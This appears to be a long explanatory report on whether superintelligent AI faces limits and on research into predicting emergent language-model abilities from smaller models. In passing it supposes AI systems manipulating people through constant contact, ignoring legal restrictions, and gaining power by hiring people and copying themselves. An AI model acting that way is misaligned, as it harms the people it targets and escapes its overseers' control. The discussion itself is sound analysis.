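An extra day of warning before a hurricane is a tiny gain compared with omniscience, but it may decide whether a city has time to evacuate. In August 2026 Google DeepMind published a model in *Nature* that can give that extra day, according to the company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reported that by September the model had predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available guidance that year, and better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

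Much about chaotic systems is still predictable. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but we can predict that July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, and that a superintelligence might find patterns we have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

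Readers of the essay on the forum LessWrong gave a better reply, pointing out that an agent can often steer a system it cannot predict. A good pinball player watches the ball, hits it when it comes near, and tries to keep it in the parts of the table where the next shot is easy, all without calculating 13 bounces ahead. If errors double every two days and an agent measures and corrects the system every day, errors grow by only about 40 per cent between corrections. Chaos can even help the agent, because the effect of a small push grows as fast as a small error does.

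An agent using this kind of control can steer only as far ahead as it can predict, because it has to know what its push will do. One of the readers added that the control works "only with ongoing intervention", because a chaotic system drifts away once the agent loses contact. Opponents who react quickly can also undo each push before it grows. Steering a chaotic system therefore requires sensors, access and time, which depend more on an agent's power than on its capability.

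Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos might protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. They say it is still an open question whether the whole brain does too, but if it does, even a superintelligence could not predict every response. This limit may not matter much, because human con artists manipulate people without predicting their neurons. They keep talking to the victim and adjust to each reply. One reader suggested that if an AI manipulator also depended on constant contact, a nature retreat might be enough to clear its influence.

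### Computational difficulty

Some problems are hard even when all the facts are known. Suppose a problem involves n yes-or-no choices and the only way to solve it is to try all 2^n combinations. A machine that checks a billion combinations a second needs about 36 years for n = 60. A machine a million times faster reaches only n = 80 in the same time, because a million is about 2^20. At n = 300, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

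Physics adds a further limit, because erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. A computer that erased one bit per combination would use up the Sun's entire output for a year at about n = 181. A colder or better-designed computer could use less energy, but each tenfold saving would add only about 3 to n.

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on this kind of difficulty. It uses keys of 128 bits or more, and a machine testing a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. No amount of intelligence makes guessing much faster. An intelligent attacker would look for a way to avoid guessing, such as a mistake in the software or an employee who will hand over the password.

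The same reply applies much more widely, because many real problems have shortcuts. The number of possible routes between two cities grows exponentially with the number of road junctions, yet a phone can quickly find the shortest one by ruling out most of the others without checking them. Approximate answers are also often good enough. A delivery company can accept a route 1 per cent longer than the best one, and finding such a route can be much easier than proving which is the best.

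AI has found shortcuts that people had missed. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes. DeepMind's AlphaFold has learned from known proteins which shapes are likely, so it doesn't search through every possibility. According to *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay against sceptics of superintelligence, human methods levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy, while AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent.

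AlphaFold could succeed because the problem had a structure to learn. Real proteins fold quickly and reliably, and related proteins fold in similar ways. Encryption keys, by contrast, are chosen to have no such pattern. Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no shortcut, such as working out who wins from any given position in a version of chess played on boards of any size. For a far larger group of problems, they strongly suspect that there is no general shortcut but have not proved it. Whether one exists is the question known as P versus NP. Complexity theory therefore sets limits, but it rarely shows whether a particular practical problem, such as designing a drug, lies beyond them.

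### Bottlenecks outside the mind

Even a mind that knows what to do may have to wait for things to happen in the world. The best-known account of this limit is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expects AI to transform the world. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little.

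Amodei proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He borrows the concept from economics, where the marginal return to something is the benefit of adding one more unit of it. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it has run out of planes, the marginal return to pilots is low.

He names five things that could hold a very intelligent system back:

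- The outside world has its own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing, as they are in particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir".

A simple formula shows how severe such a bottleneck could be. Suppose that output depends on intelligence I and physical capacity K (laboratories, machines and materials) as follows:

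Y = 2 / (1/I + 1/K)

If intelligence (I) and physical capacity (K) both start at 1, output is 1. Raising intelligence alone tenfold increases output to 1.8. Raising it a millionfold brings output almost to 2, and no further increase can push it past 2. This ceiling exists because the formula assumes that neither input can fully replace the other. If intelligence could fully replace physical capacity, there would be no ceiling. Nobody has measured whether it could for AI far beyond today's, and the answer surely differs between writing software and building dams.

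The formula also holds K fixed, which is reasonable for a month but not for a decade. Amodei makes this point himself. Greater intelligence might make it possible to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or help to build a larger particle accelerator. He expects the bottlenecks to dominate at first, but AI to get around most of them over time. His list overlaps with Kevin Kelly's complaint about "thinkism", but his conclusion is far more optimistic. He thinks such AI might defeat most diseases in five to ten years.

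For biology, Amodei gives evidence that good ideas are scarcer than experiments. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. He concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

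This is a good argument, but it relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks like an obvious missed opportunity because we know it worked. Biologists in the 1980s also knew of thousands of other curiosities that led nowhere, and only experiments could have shown them which ones were useful. A more intelligent researcher would choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but it is hard to say how many fewer.

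Others think Amodei overestimates how much the bottlenecks will limit AI. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei machines of loving grace* objected that he gives no reason why AI would stop improving at about the level of the best humans. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that its effect on the world will be smaller than people imagine because returns to intelligence diminish. That answers the objection only if the returns diminish quickly. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Forethought and Amodei are much closer to each other than to people who expect ordinary growth.

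Unlike the other limits, the restrictions that people impose are ones a system could ignore. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect the law and avoid harming anyone, and says that with any other kind "we're back to talking about risks". Somebody who wanted to release a poison, for example, would not have to wait for a clinical trial as a drug company does.

### AI as a normal technology

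The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much more weight on these outside limits. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to arrive over decades. The essay's summary, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), says that "the slippery concepts of 'intelligence' and 'superintelligence'" have clouded people's reasoning. They use the concepts of capability and power instead. They argue that power is what matters for society, and that humans owe most of theirs to tools and institutions and relatively little to bigger brains.

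Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis that a new capability affects society through a long chain of events, including building a product, learning to use it, and changing organisations and laws. On this view, many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and it can't remove them by redesigning itself. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say little about recursive self-improvement, though they accept that capabilities may keep improving rapidly.

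The argument is convincing about how fast AI will change hospitals or air traffic control, but less convincing about how dangerous AI will be. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Their case for safety depends instead on whether defenders can gain as much from AI as attackers do.

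*AI is not normal technology* also disputes the split between intelligence and power. It grants that the most powerful people in the world are not the most intelligent, but notes that they hire intelligent people. On this view, intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient, and an AI system could supply the rest by hiring people and running copies of itself. This seems right but incomplete, because the system would first have to acquire the money to hire people and the trust or legal standing to keep them.

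In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes tasks in which humans are limited by computing power, such as chess, from tasks limited by their own nature, such as writing, or by missing knowledge, such as medical research. He concludes that most tasks are not like chess. In the essay itself, he and Kapoor argue that humans are already near the limit in forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially people who work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

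Their reason for forecasting is "irreducible error", the error that remains however well anyone reasons from the available data. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning, given everything anyone could find out. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), so lower scores are better. The ideal forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.22. If good human teams are already this close to the ideal, a superintelligence could barely improve on their forecasts.

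The example works because it assumes the true chance is known, but in reality nobody knows how low the irreducible error is. Before AlphaFold, protein researchers might have taken their 40 per cent for a natural limit. The limit also falls as data improve, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, and a system that could read far more than any team might find useful evidence that the team had missed.

The writer Scott Alexander objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded accurate political forecasts, so humans are unlikely to have reached the maximum possible accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they meant the ability of trained people with good tools, including AI, rather than biological ability, so a better AI would also improve the human side of the comparison. *AI is not normal technology* answers that this makes their claim nearly true by definition,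 because any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in humans.

Chess supports that criticism. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer team up, and argued until at least 2017 that such teams beat the best computers playing alone. According to the essay, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. If the same happens in forecasting, "humans with AI" will match AI alone only because the humans add nothing. The prediction is informative only if it compares AI with people using simple tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor's original wording did. According to *AI is not normal technology*, early results already count against that prediction.

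### Human training data

The last argument concerns how developers train today's systems. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) argues that models that learn by predicting human text would probably not develop "alien abilities", meaning abilities unknown to humankind. To predict what a character in a story will say next, for example, it helps to work out what that character wants and knows, so a model picks up reasoning and an understanding of other minds as side effects of prediction. But human abilities shaped human language, so human abilities should be enough to understand it.

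Nolfi does not conclude that humans will always perform better. One model can combine the knowledge of people in every field, and can process thousands of words at once without forgetting any. Skills can also reinforce each other. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a single network to play many Atari games by imitating a separate expert program for each one. The network outperformed some of those programs.

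Even for text alone, his conclusion is open to doubt. People write down many things they did not invent, such as experimental results, share prices and the positions of planets. The best way to predict the next number in a table of measurements is to understand what produced it, and the people who recorded the numbers often did not. So a model could in principle learn things from text that none of the writers knew. It is unclear how much models learn this way, since they could reduce their error more easily by learning ordinary facts and grammar.

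A bigger problem for the argument is that developers no longer rely on prediction alone. Nolfi contrasts language models with systems that learn by trial and error, which he does not see as bounded in this way. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and discovered strategies unknown to humans. Developers now train language models similarly on checkable tasks such as proofs and code. By Nolfi's reasoning, the human limit should not apply to what models learn from this training.

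Trial and error is also limited, because training can reward only what the model sometimes gets right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For 100 attempts, that chance is 63 per cent if p is one in a hundred. If p is one in a million, it is about one in ten thousand, so the model will almost certainly learn nothing. Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems, each of which makes slightly harder ones achievable. A model could far surpass human ability this way if there are enough intermediate steps and a reliable check at each one.

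Nolfi's argument is still largely persuasive in fields where answers are hard to check, such as diplomacy. But a system could be powerful without alien abilities. *AI is not normal technology* asks readers to imagine a million copies of John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, working together at machine speed. Each copy would have only human abilities, but together they might make discoveries that no human had foreseen.

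### What the limits rule out

No AI could be all-knowing. Weather is chaotic, so no AI will forecast it for a chosen day ten years from now, and sound encryption has too many possible keys for any AI to crack it by trying them all. Physical law also prevents any AI from being all-powerful. Claims that AI will be godlike in either sense are therefore mistaken, but few of the people who expect superintelligence mean that.

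Humans face the same limits, so these arguments do not show that an AI system's lead over people must be small. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay imagined an AI equivalent to 10 trillion unusually intelligent people, working together at 100 times human speed and controlling trillions of robots. This AI would still have to wait for cells to grow and could not predict next year's storms, but it would be equivalent to more than a thousand times today's population and could use the robots to carry out its plans.

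## Experiments on whether new abilities appear suddenly and can be predicted

Theory alone cannot settle whether people could predict the arrival of a very capable AI, but experiments can help. Developers have trained thousands of language models of different sizes, so researchers can check whether they could have predicted the large models' abilities from the small ones. If abilities often appear without warning, the next, larger model might do things nobody expects, which is part of what people mean when they call AI godlike. That part of the claim is much weaker if abilities grow smoothly or appear at points researchers can calculate beforehand.

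### The first evidence of sudden jumps

The debate's terms come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a graph of test scores against training compute, scores for an emergent ability stay at the level of random guessing, then climb steeply.

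Arithmetic is one of Wei and colleagues' clearest examples of an ability that appears suddenly. The test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, and each model was given a couple of worked examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train, did sharply better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in unscrambling the letters of a word and answering questions in Persian. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

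Another of their cases shows experts misjudging what a model lacked. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the design of the network might be at fault, and proposed training a different kind of network of about the same size. Google later built PaLM, a much larger model with the same basic design as GPT-3, and the version with 540 billion parameters beat chance. A different design might also have worked, but it wasn't necessary for beating chance.

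The model size at which an ability appears depends on how the model is trained. DeepMind's Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do well on MMLU, but its successor Chinchilla needed only 70 billion, because DeepMind used a similar amount of compute to train a smaller model on more text. Wei and colleagues accept that better data could lower the thresholds further. A forecast based on one training method may therefore fail for the next.

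### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

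| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Improving the underlying skill from 0.5 to 0.8 is a large gain, but it hardly changes the final score. A smaller gain, from 0.8 to 0.99, raises the score from 11 to 90 per cent. A short test can hide the early progress completely. With 200 questions, a model at 0.5 would most likely get every question wrong, and researchers would record that it could not do the task at all.

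When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave models credit for each correct digit in addition problems, scores improved steadily as the models grew instead of jumping suddenly, Quanta Magazine reported. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage of a sudden jump "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing marking might disguise gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the correct answer rose even while the scores stayed near zero. But they pointed out that nobody could predict from this how large a model would have to be for its scores to rise sharply.

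A better reply to Schaeffer is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice. A bank transfer with one of the account number's ten digits wrong goes to the wrong account, and a computer program with one wrong symbol may not run. A model that goes from getting 11 per cent of whole answers right to 90 per cent has gained an ability for anyone who needs the whole answer, even if its accuracy on each digit improved smoothly.

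Even so, the argument matters for forecasting AI, because a sudden change can still be predictable. Someone who knew that p was rising steadily, and knew the scoring rule, could calculate roughly when the score would jump. But the scoring rule magnifies any error in the forecast of p. If a researcher predicts that p will be 0.9 and could be wrong by 0.03 either way, the predicted score ranges from 25 to 48 per cent. The problem is much worse for longer answers. For an answer of 100 tokens, the chance of getting every token right is 13 per cent if p is 0.98, 37 per cent if it is 0.99, and 61 per cent if it is 0.995. Real models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it suggests that success at long tasks will be harder to forecast than success at short ones, even if the underlying skill improves smoothly.

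### Evidence that some jumps are real

Schaeffer and his colleagues accepted that some jumps could be genuine, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes, and encouraged researchers to look for changes inside the models.

The best-known candidate is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on puzzles such as modular arithmetic, which works like a clock face, where nine plus five is two. A network would first memorise its training examples while still failing on new ones. Long after it was answering the training examples almost perfectly, its accuracy on new ones rose from near chance to near perfect. The answer to each puzzle was a single symbol, so the ten-token calculation cannot explain the jump. Grokking shows that training can suddenly change what a network does, but it happens over time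 in one small network, so it provides little evidence about what happens when developers build a larger one.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives more direct evidence. It compares models by their average penalty on text, which scaling laws predict, instead of by size. On MMLU and a similar test called C-Eval, accuracy stayed flat until the penalty fell below a certain level, then began to climb. Although each answer on these tests is a single letter, accuracy could still create a false jump, because a model gets no credit for the right option until it gives that option a higher probability than any other. The researchers therefore also recorded the probability of the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across all the options. A model that gives each of four options 25 per cent has a Brier score of 0.75,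 while one that gives the right option 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each has a score of 0.12. Both measures change with small shifts in the model's confidence, yet they began to improve at the same penalty level as accuracy.

This is decent evidence against the view that scoring rules fully explain the sudden jumps. It is less clear what the models suddenly learned. To do well on MMLU, a model needs to know subjects such as history and medicine and to answer in the required multiple-choice format. Earlier work suggests that learning the format causes most of the jump, so a model might gain knowledge gradually but learn to answer with a letter suddenly.

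Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that sudden jumps can also come from luck. A number called the seed determines the network's random starting values and the random order of its training data. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they cannot tell how much the result depends on the seed. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure of error. As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

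This can produce a jump. Suppose that four models of increasing size have a 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent chance of learning a skill. If a researcher trains one model of each size, there is about a 71 per cent chance of a clean break, where the models below some size all fail and the rest all succeed. Another researcher using different random seeds could easily find the break at a different size. The jump is real, because each model either has the skill or lacks it, but its position depends partly on chance.

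Zhao and colleagues found the same thing in larger models, though less directly. Training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so they took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced their last layers with random numbers and trained them again on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the smaller model's 80 runs fell into two groups. Some scored near zero because they never learned the multiple-choice format, and the rest scored at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All 80 runs of the larger model scored about 25 per cent or more. This method is very different from training a frontier model from scratch, and luck may matter less in very large models. But if it does matter there, a company that trains one frontier model at a time could not learn from that model alone how likely its abilities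 were.

### Which meaning of "emergent" matters

Part of the dispute is about what "emergence" means. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the idea to an 1877 work by George Henry Lewes and a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts have properties that require new laws to describe them. By this standard, a sharp rise on a graph is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Berti and colleagues prefer a stricter test from the complexity scientists David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. Under this test, an ability is most convincingly emergent if researchers can find a simple mechanism inside the network that explains it without tracking billions of separate weights. Researchers have not yet applied the test to most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei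 and colleagues listed.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues that emergence is real whatever the graphs look like, and compares neural networks to chaotic systems such as the weather. He cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about 10^−10 affected the trained network as much as replacing all the weights with new random ones. This is much better evidence that a network's individual weights are unpredictable than that its behavior is. Developers start every training run with random weights and still forecast the average penalty well.

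The most useful question for judging claims about godlike AI is whether people could have predicted an ability before it appeared. Whether the ability is emergent in Anderson's sense doesn't settle this, since an emergent ability could be easy to forecast and a statistical accident could surprise everyone. Searching for mechanisms may also help with forecasting, because a mechanism that takes time to form could give early warning of the ability it produces.

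### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

In March 2023, OpenAI published a successful forecast of an ability in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company predicted how well GPT-4 would do on part of HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. It based the prediction on models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and showed on a graph that the prediction had been close. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size. The forecast used the relation

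average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^−k

where C is training compute and OpenAI estimated α and k from the smaller models. The logarithm undoes the effect of all-or-nothing marking. If a program needs ten correct tokens, the chance of success is p^10, but its logarithm is just ten times the logarithm of p, which changes smoothly. For example, a pass rate of 10 per cent corresponds to a value of 2.3. If k is 0.3, every tenfold increase in compute halves that value, so the pass rate rises to 32 per cent, then 56, then 75.

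This method works only if the smaller models succeed at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI's forecast also covered only part of the test, and according to the report, performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow. Later that year, Altman called GPT-5's new abilities "a fun guessing game". OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's coding score does not contradict this, because forecasting a score on a test it already had is much easier than listing everything a new model will be able to do.

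*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far ahead such forecasts can reach by using smaller or less-trained Pythia models to predict the already known success rate of Pythia-12B, a public model with 12 billion parameters. The forecasts were useful if they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's compute, and unreliable otherwise. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a factor of 100 corresponds to slightly less than three years of growth. That would be a reasonable amount of warning, but the result comes from one family of old models, and the same factor may not apply at the frontier.

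An ability that no small model shows is harder to predict. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) addresses this by giving small models extra training on the task, which can bring out the ability earlier. The researchers repeat this with less and less extra data, track how the threshold at which the ability appears moves, and work out where it would be for a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. They tried the method on MMLU, school maths problems, common-sense questions and judgments about grammar, and located the threshold to within 0.1 nats in all four. Nats are the unit of the average penalty when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

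An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in compute, because loss changes slowly with compute. In the scaling law from the first section, if both exponents are 0.3 and compute is spent in the best proportions, the removable part of the penalty falls as the 0.15 power of compute. If that part is now 0.5 nats, reducing it by 0.1 takes more than four times as much compute, which could be the difference between this year's model and next year's. The researchers could check their predictions because the four abilities had already appeared in larger models, but this also made the test weaker than a real forecast.

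A few successful forecasts do not show that most abilities are predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They found that as the average penalty fell, performance followed a simple curve on only 18 of them (39 per cent). Small changes in the experimental setup could also alter the result. On the CommonsenseQA test, scores rose and fell irregularly in one group's experiments but improved smoothly in another's, although both groups had trained models on the same text. The second group's models had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

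Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks into several groups, and only one of these was sudden breakthroughs, so the results don't show that 61 per cent of abilities appear suddenly. On some tasks the models got worse as they grew, and on others the scores were noisy, went up and down, or had no trend at all. All of these patterns make forecasting harder, but a score that fluctuates around the same level is not evidence of hidden powers. Some of the irregularity may also come from poor experiments. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second group's results because the models were too similar to one another. The first group tested a wider range of models and found a clearer trend.

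Poor tuning can also hide a pattern. Developers have to choose settings for each training run, such as how quickly the weights change. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, estimated scaling laws from models with 4 to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 to 134 million, and made a final test at 268 million. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were especially sensitive to the settings. At 4 million parameters, only 8 per cent of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million.

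This suggests that models are more regular than many earlier experiments implied. But the laws predicted well only to about one order of magnitude beyond the data. When the researchers refitted the law to different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because the samples gave very different estimates of E, the part of the penalty that remains at any scale. Models with the same penalty tend to have the same abilities if the training data stay fixed, but researchers still have to find out what those abilities are.

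### Predicting later models and the rest of a training run

By February 2026, experts had not agreed on how predictable new abilities are. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from more than 100 experts, says that specific abilities "can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily". It gives the example of models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. It also says researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make such jumps easier to predict. Several groups published new methods later that year.

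Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how well the best models do for a given amount of initial training compute, after developers have finished improving them. They don't try to predict the score of any particular model. Using results from about 7,000 versions of publicly available models on six tests, they drew an S-shaped curve for each test, rising with compute and then levelling off, that 98 per cent of models should fall below. They fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98 per cent.

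These results are useful to a developer with a fixed budget, but the forecasts were modest. The researchers usually predicted only the next three months, and they left out new models that had used more compute than the earlier ones, to avoid extrapolating. The forecasts failed most clearly in mathematics, where new models kept scoring above the boundary and where AI later made some of its most impressive advances. The initial training of these new models was no larger, so the gains presumably came from better methods, including those that developers apply after the initial training.

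Other researchers predict how a model will develop during its own training. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do this, using 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first fifth of a new run, the predictor estimated scores on 66 tasks for the rest of it. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers had given the formula the true future values of the average penalty. The new runs included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different type of network. The predictor's estimates of its own uncertainty were also quite accurate, since ranges that should have contained 80 per cent of the results contained 77.6 per cent.

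This high accuracy weakens the argument that no pattern exists in the tasks where simple curves fail. The irregular curves may follow patterns too complicated for a formula with four parameters. But the predictor was trained on other models' performance on similar tests, and it starts with a fifth of the new run already complete. It would have much less relevant data if an ability had never appeared in any of those models.

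In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for progress that doesn't yet show in a model's answers. They give the model a worked solution to a problem and measure how well it predicts each step from the ones before. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still give the correct next step a high probability. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using measurements up to step 80,000 of its training to predict its scores on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on the average penalty and 5.5 for forecasts based on compute.

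On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the method's error was nearly 7 percentage points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. The experiment also followed one model through one training run, so it did not test whether results from a smaller model can predict those of a larger one. Patel and colleagues also used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to choose between 25 collections of training text for a model with 1 billion. This is easier than predicting exactly how good a model will be, because it only requires predicting which of two models will be better. The best measure ranked pairs of collections correctly more than 85 per cent of the time, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's training compute.

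### Forecasting the moment an ability appears

None of these methods focuses on the sudden arrival of a new ability, which is what worries people most. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) studies this in very small models. It tests induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Anna Smith" has appeared and "Anna" comes up again, the model should predict "Smith". To do this, a network has to keep track of which token came before which, so a component that looks back at the previous token tends to form first. Howe used that component as an early warning that induction would follow.

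Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared anywhere from step 5,650 to step 7,400. The rule was to predict that it would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the early component reached a set strength. Howe set this range using half of the runs, and it was correct for all 15 of the others. The range allowed an error of only 150 steps either way, while always guessing the middle of the observed times would have been wrong by up to 875. The average penalty was just as good at predicting which runs would gain the ability first, but it usually gave only 50 steps of warning, when the jump had practically begun.

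Howe then publicly committed to the rule before testing it on new networks. This practice, called preregistration, prevents researchers from adjusting a method after seeing the results. No outside body held the registration, but a public code repository records the order of events. The rule was right 10 out of 10 times for wider networks and 9 out of 10 times for a different artificial language.

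Howe also tried hard to make the rule fail by testing it on networks that could never learn induction, for instance because all repetition had been removed from their training text. The rule gave no false alarms. Howe then invented a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for something other than induction, and the rule gave false alarms in all ten of the networks that could not learn induction. Howe stopped these by also requiring the first faint signs of copying in the network's behaviour.

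The prediction failed again when the speed of training changed, because the gap between the alarm and the ability grew to more than twice its usual length. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that induction would appear at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm goes off. This was right in all five new runs, but it means that the alarm goes off only after about 84 per cent of the training steps that lead up to induction.

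At least one sudden ability therefore has a measurable warning sign. In public models from two other projects, with up to about a billion parameters, the early component also formed before induction did. But Howe's main experiments were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and Howe says the method is not ready for frontier models. It requires a component that researchers know to look for, and they have not found one for most abilities that people worry about. Calibrating the warning also takes many training runs, while companies train each frontier model once. A company that wanted early warning of hacking skill, for example, would first have to discover what forms inside a model before that skill does, then check that the same thing does not also form in harmless models.

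### Abilities that nobody has named

All these forecasts start from an existing test. OpenAI had HumanEval, Zhang and colleagues had six standard exams, and Howe chose induction before training the networks. Without a test for an ability, a forecaster cannot plot its progress, even if it improves smoothly. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that people probably did not know everything the models of the time could do, since nobody had trained them specifically for the tasks they turned out to perform. Better forecasting does not solve this problem, but a wider range of tests would reduce it.

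The tests also cover only tasks that people can do. The sudden abilities that Wei and colleagues listed include adding numbers, unscrambling words and answering exam questions. This is very weak evidence that larger models only catch up with people, because tests of this kind, like the bar exam, could hardly have shown anything else. A forecast that a future model will get a perfect score would be the same whether the model will be slightly or vastly better than the people who wrote the test.

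Patel and colleagues' method has a similar limit: it requires showing the model an expert's worked solution, so it cannot be used on problems that nobody has solved. They suggest that specialists could write solutions for problems that models cannot yet solve, which would help forecast when AI will match those specialists.

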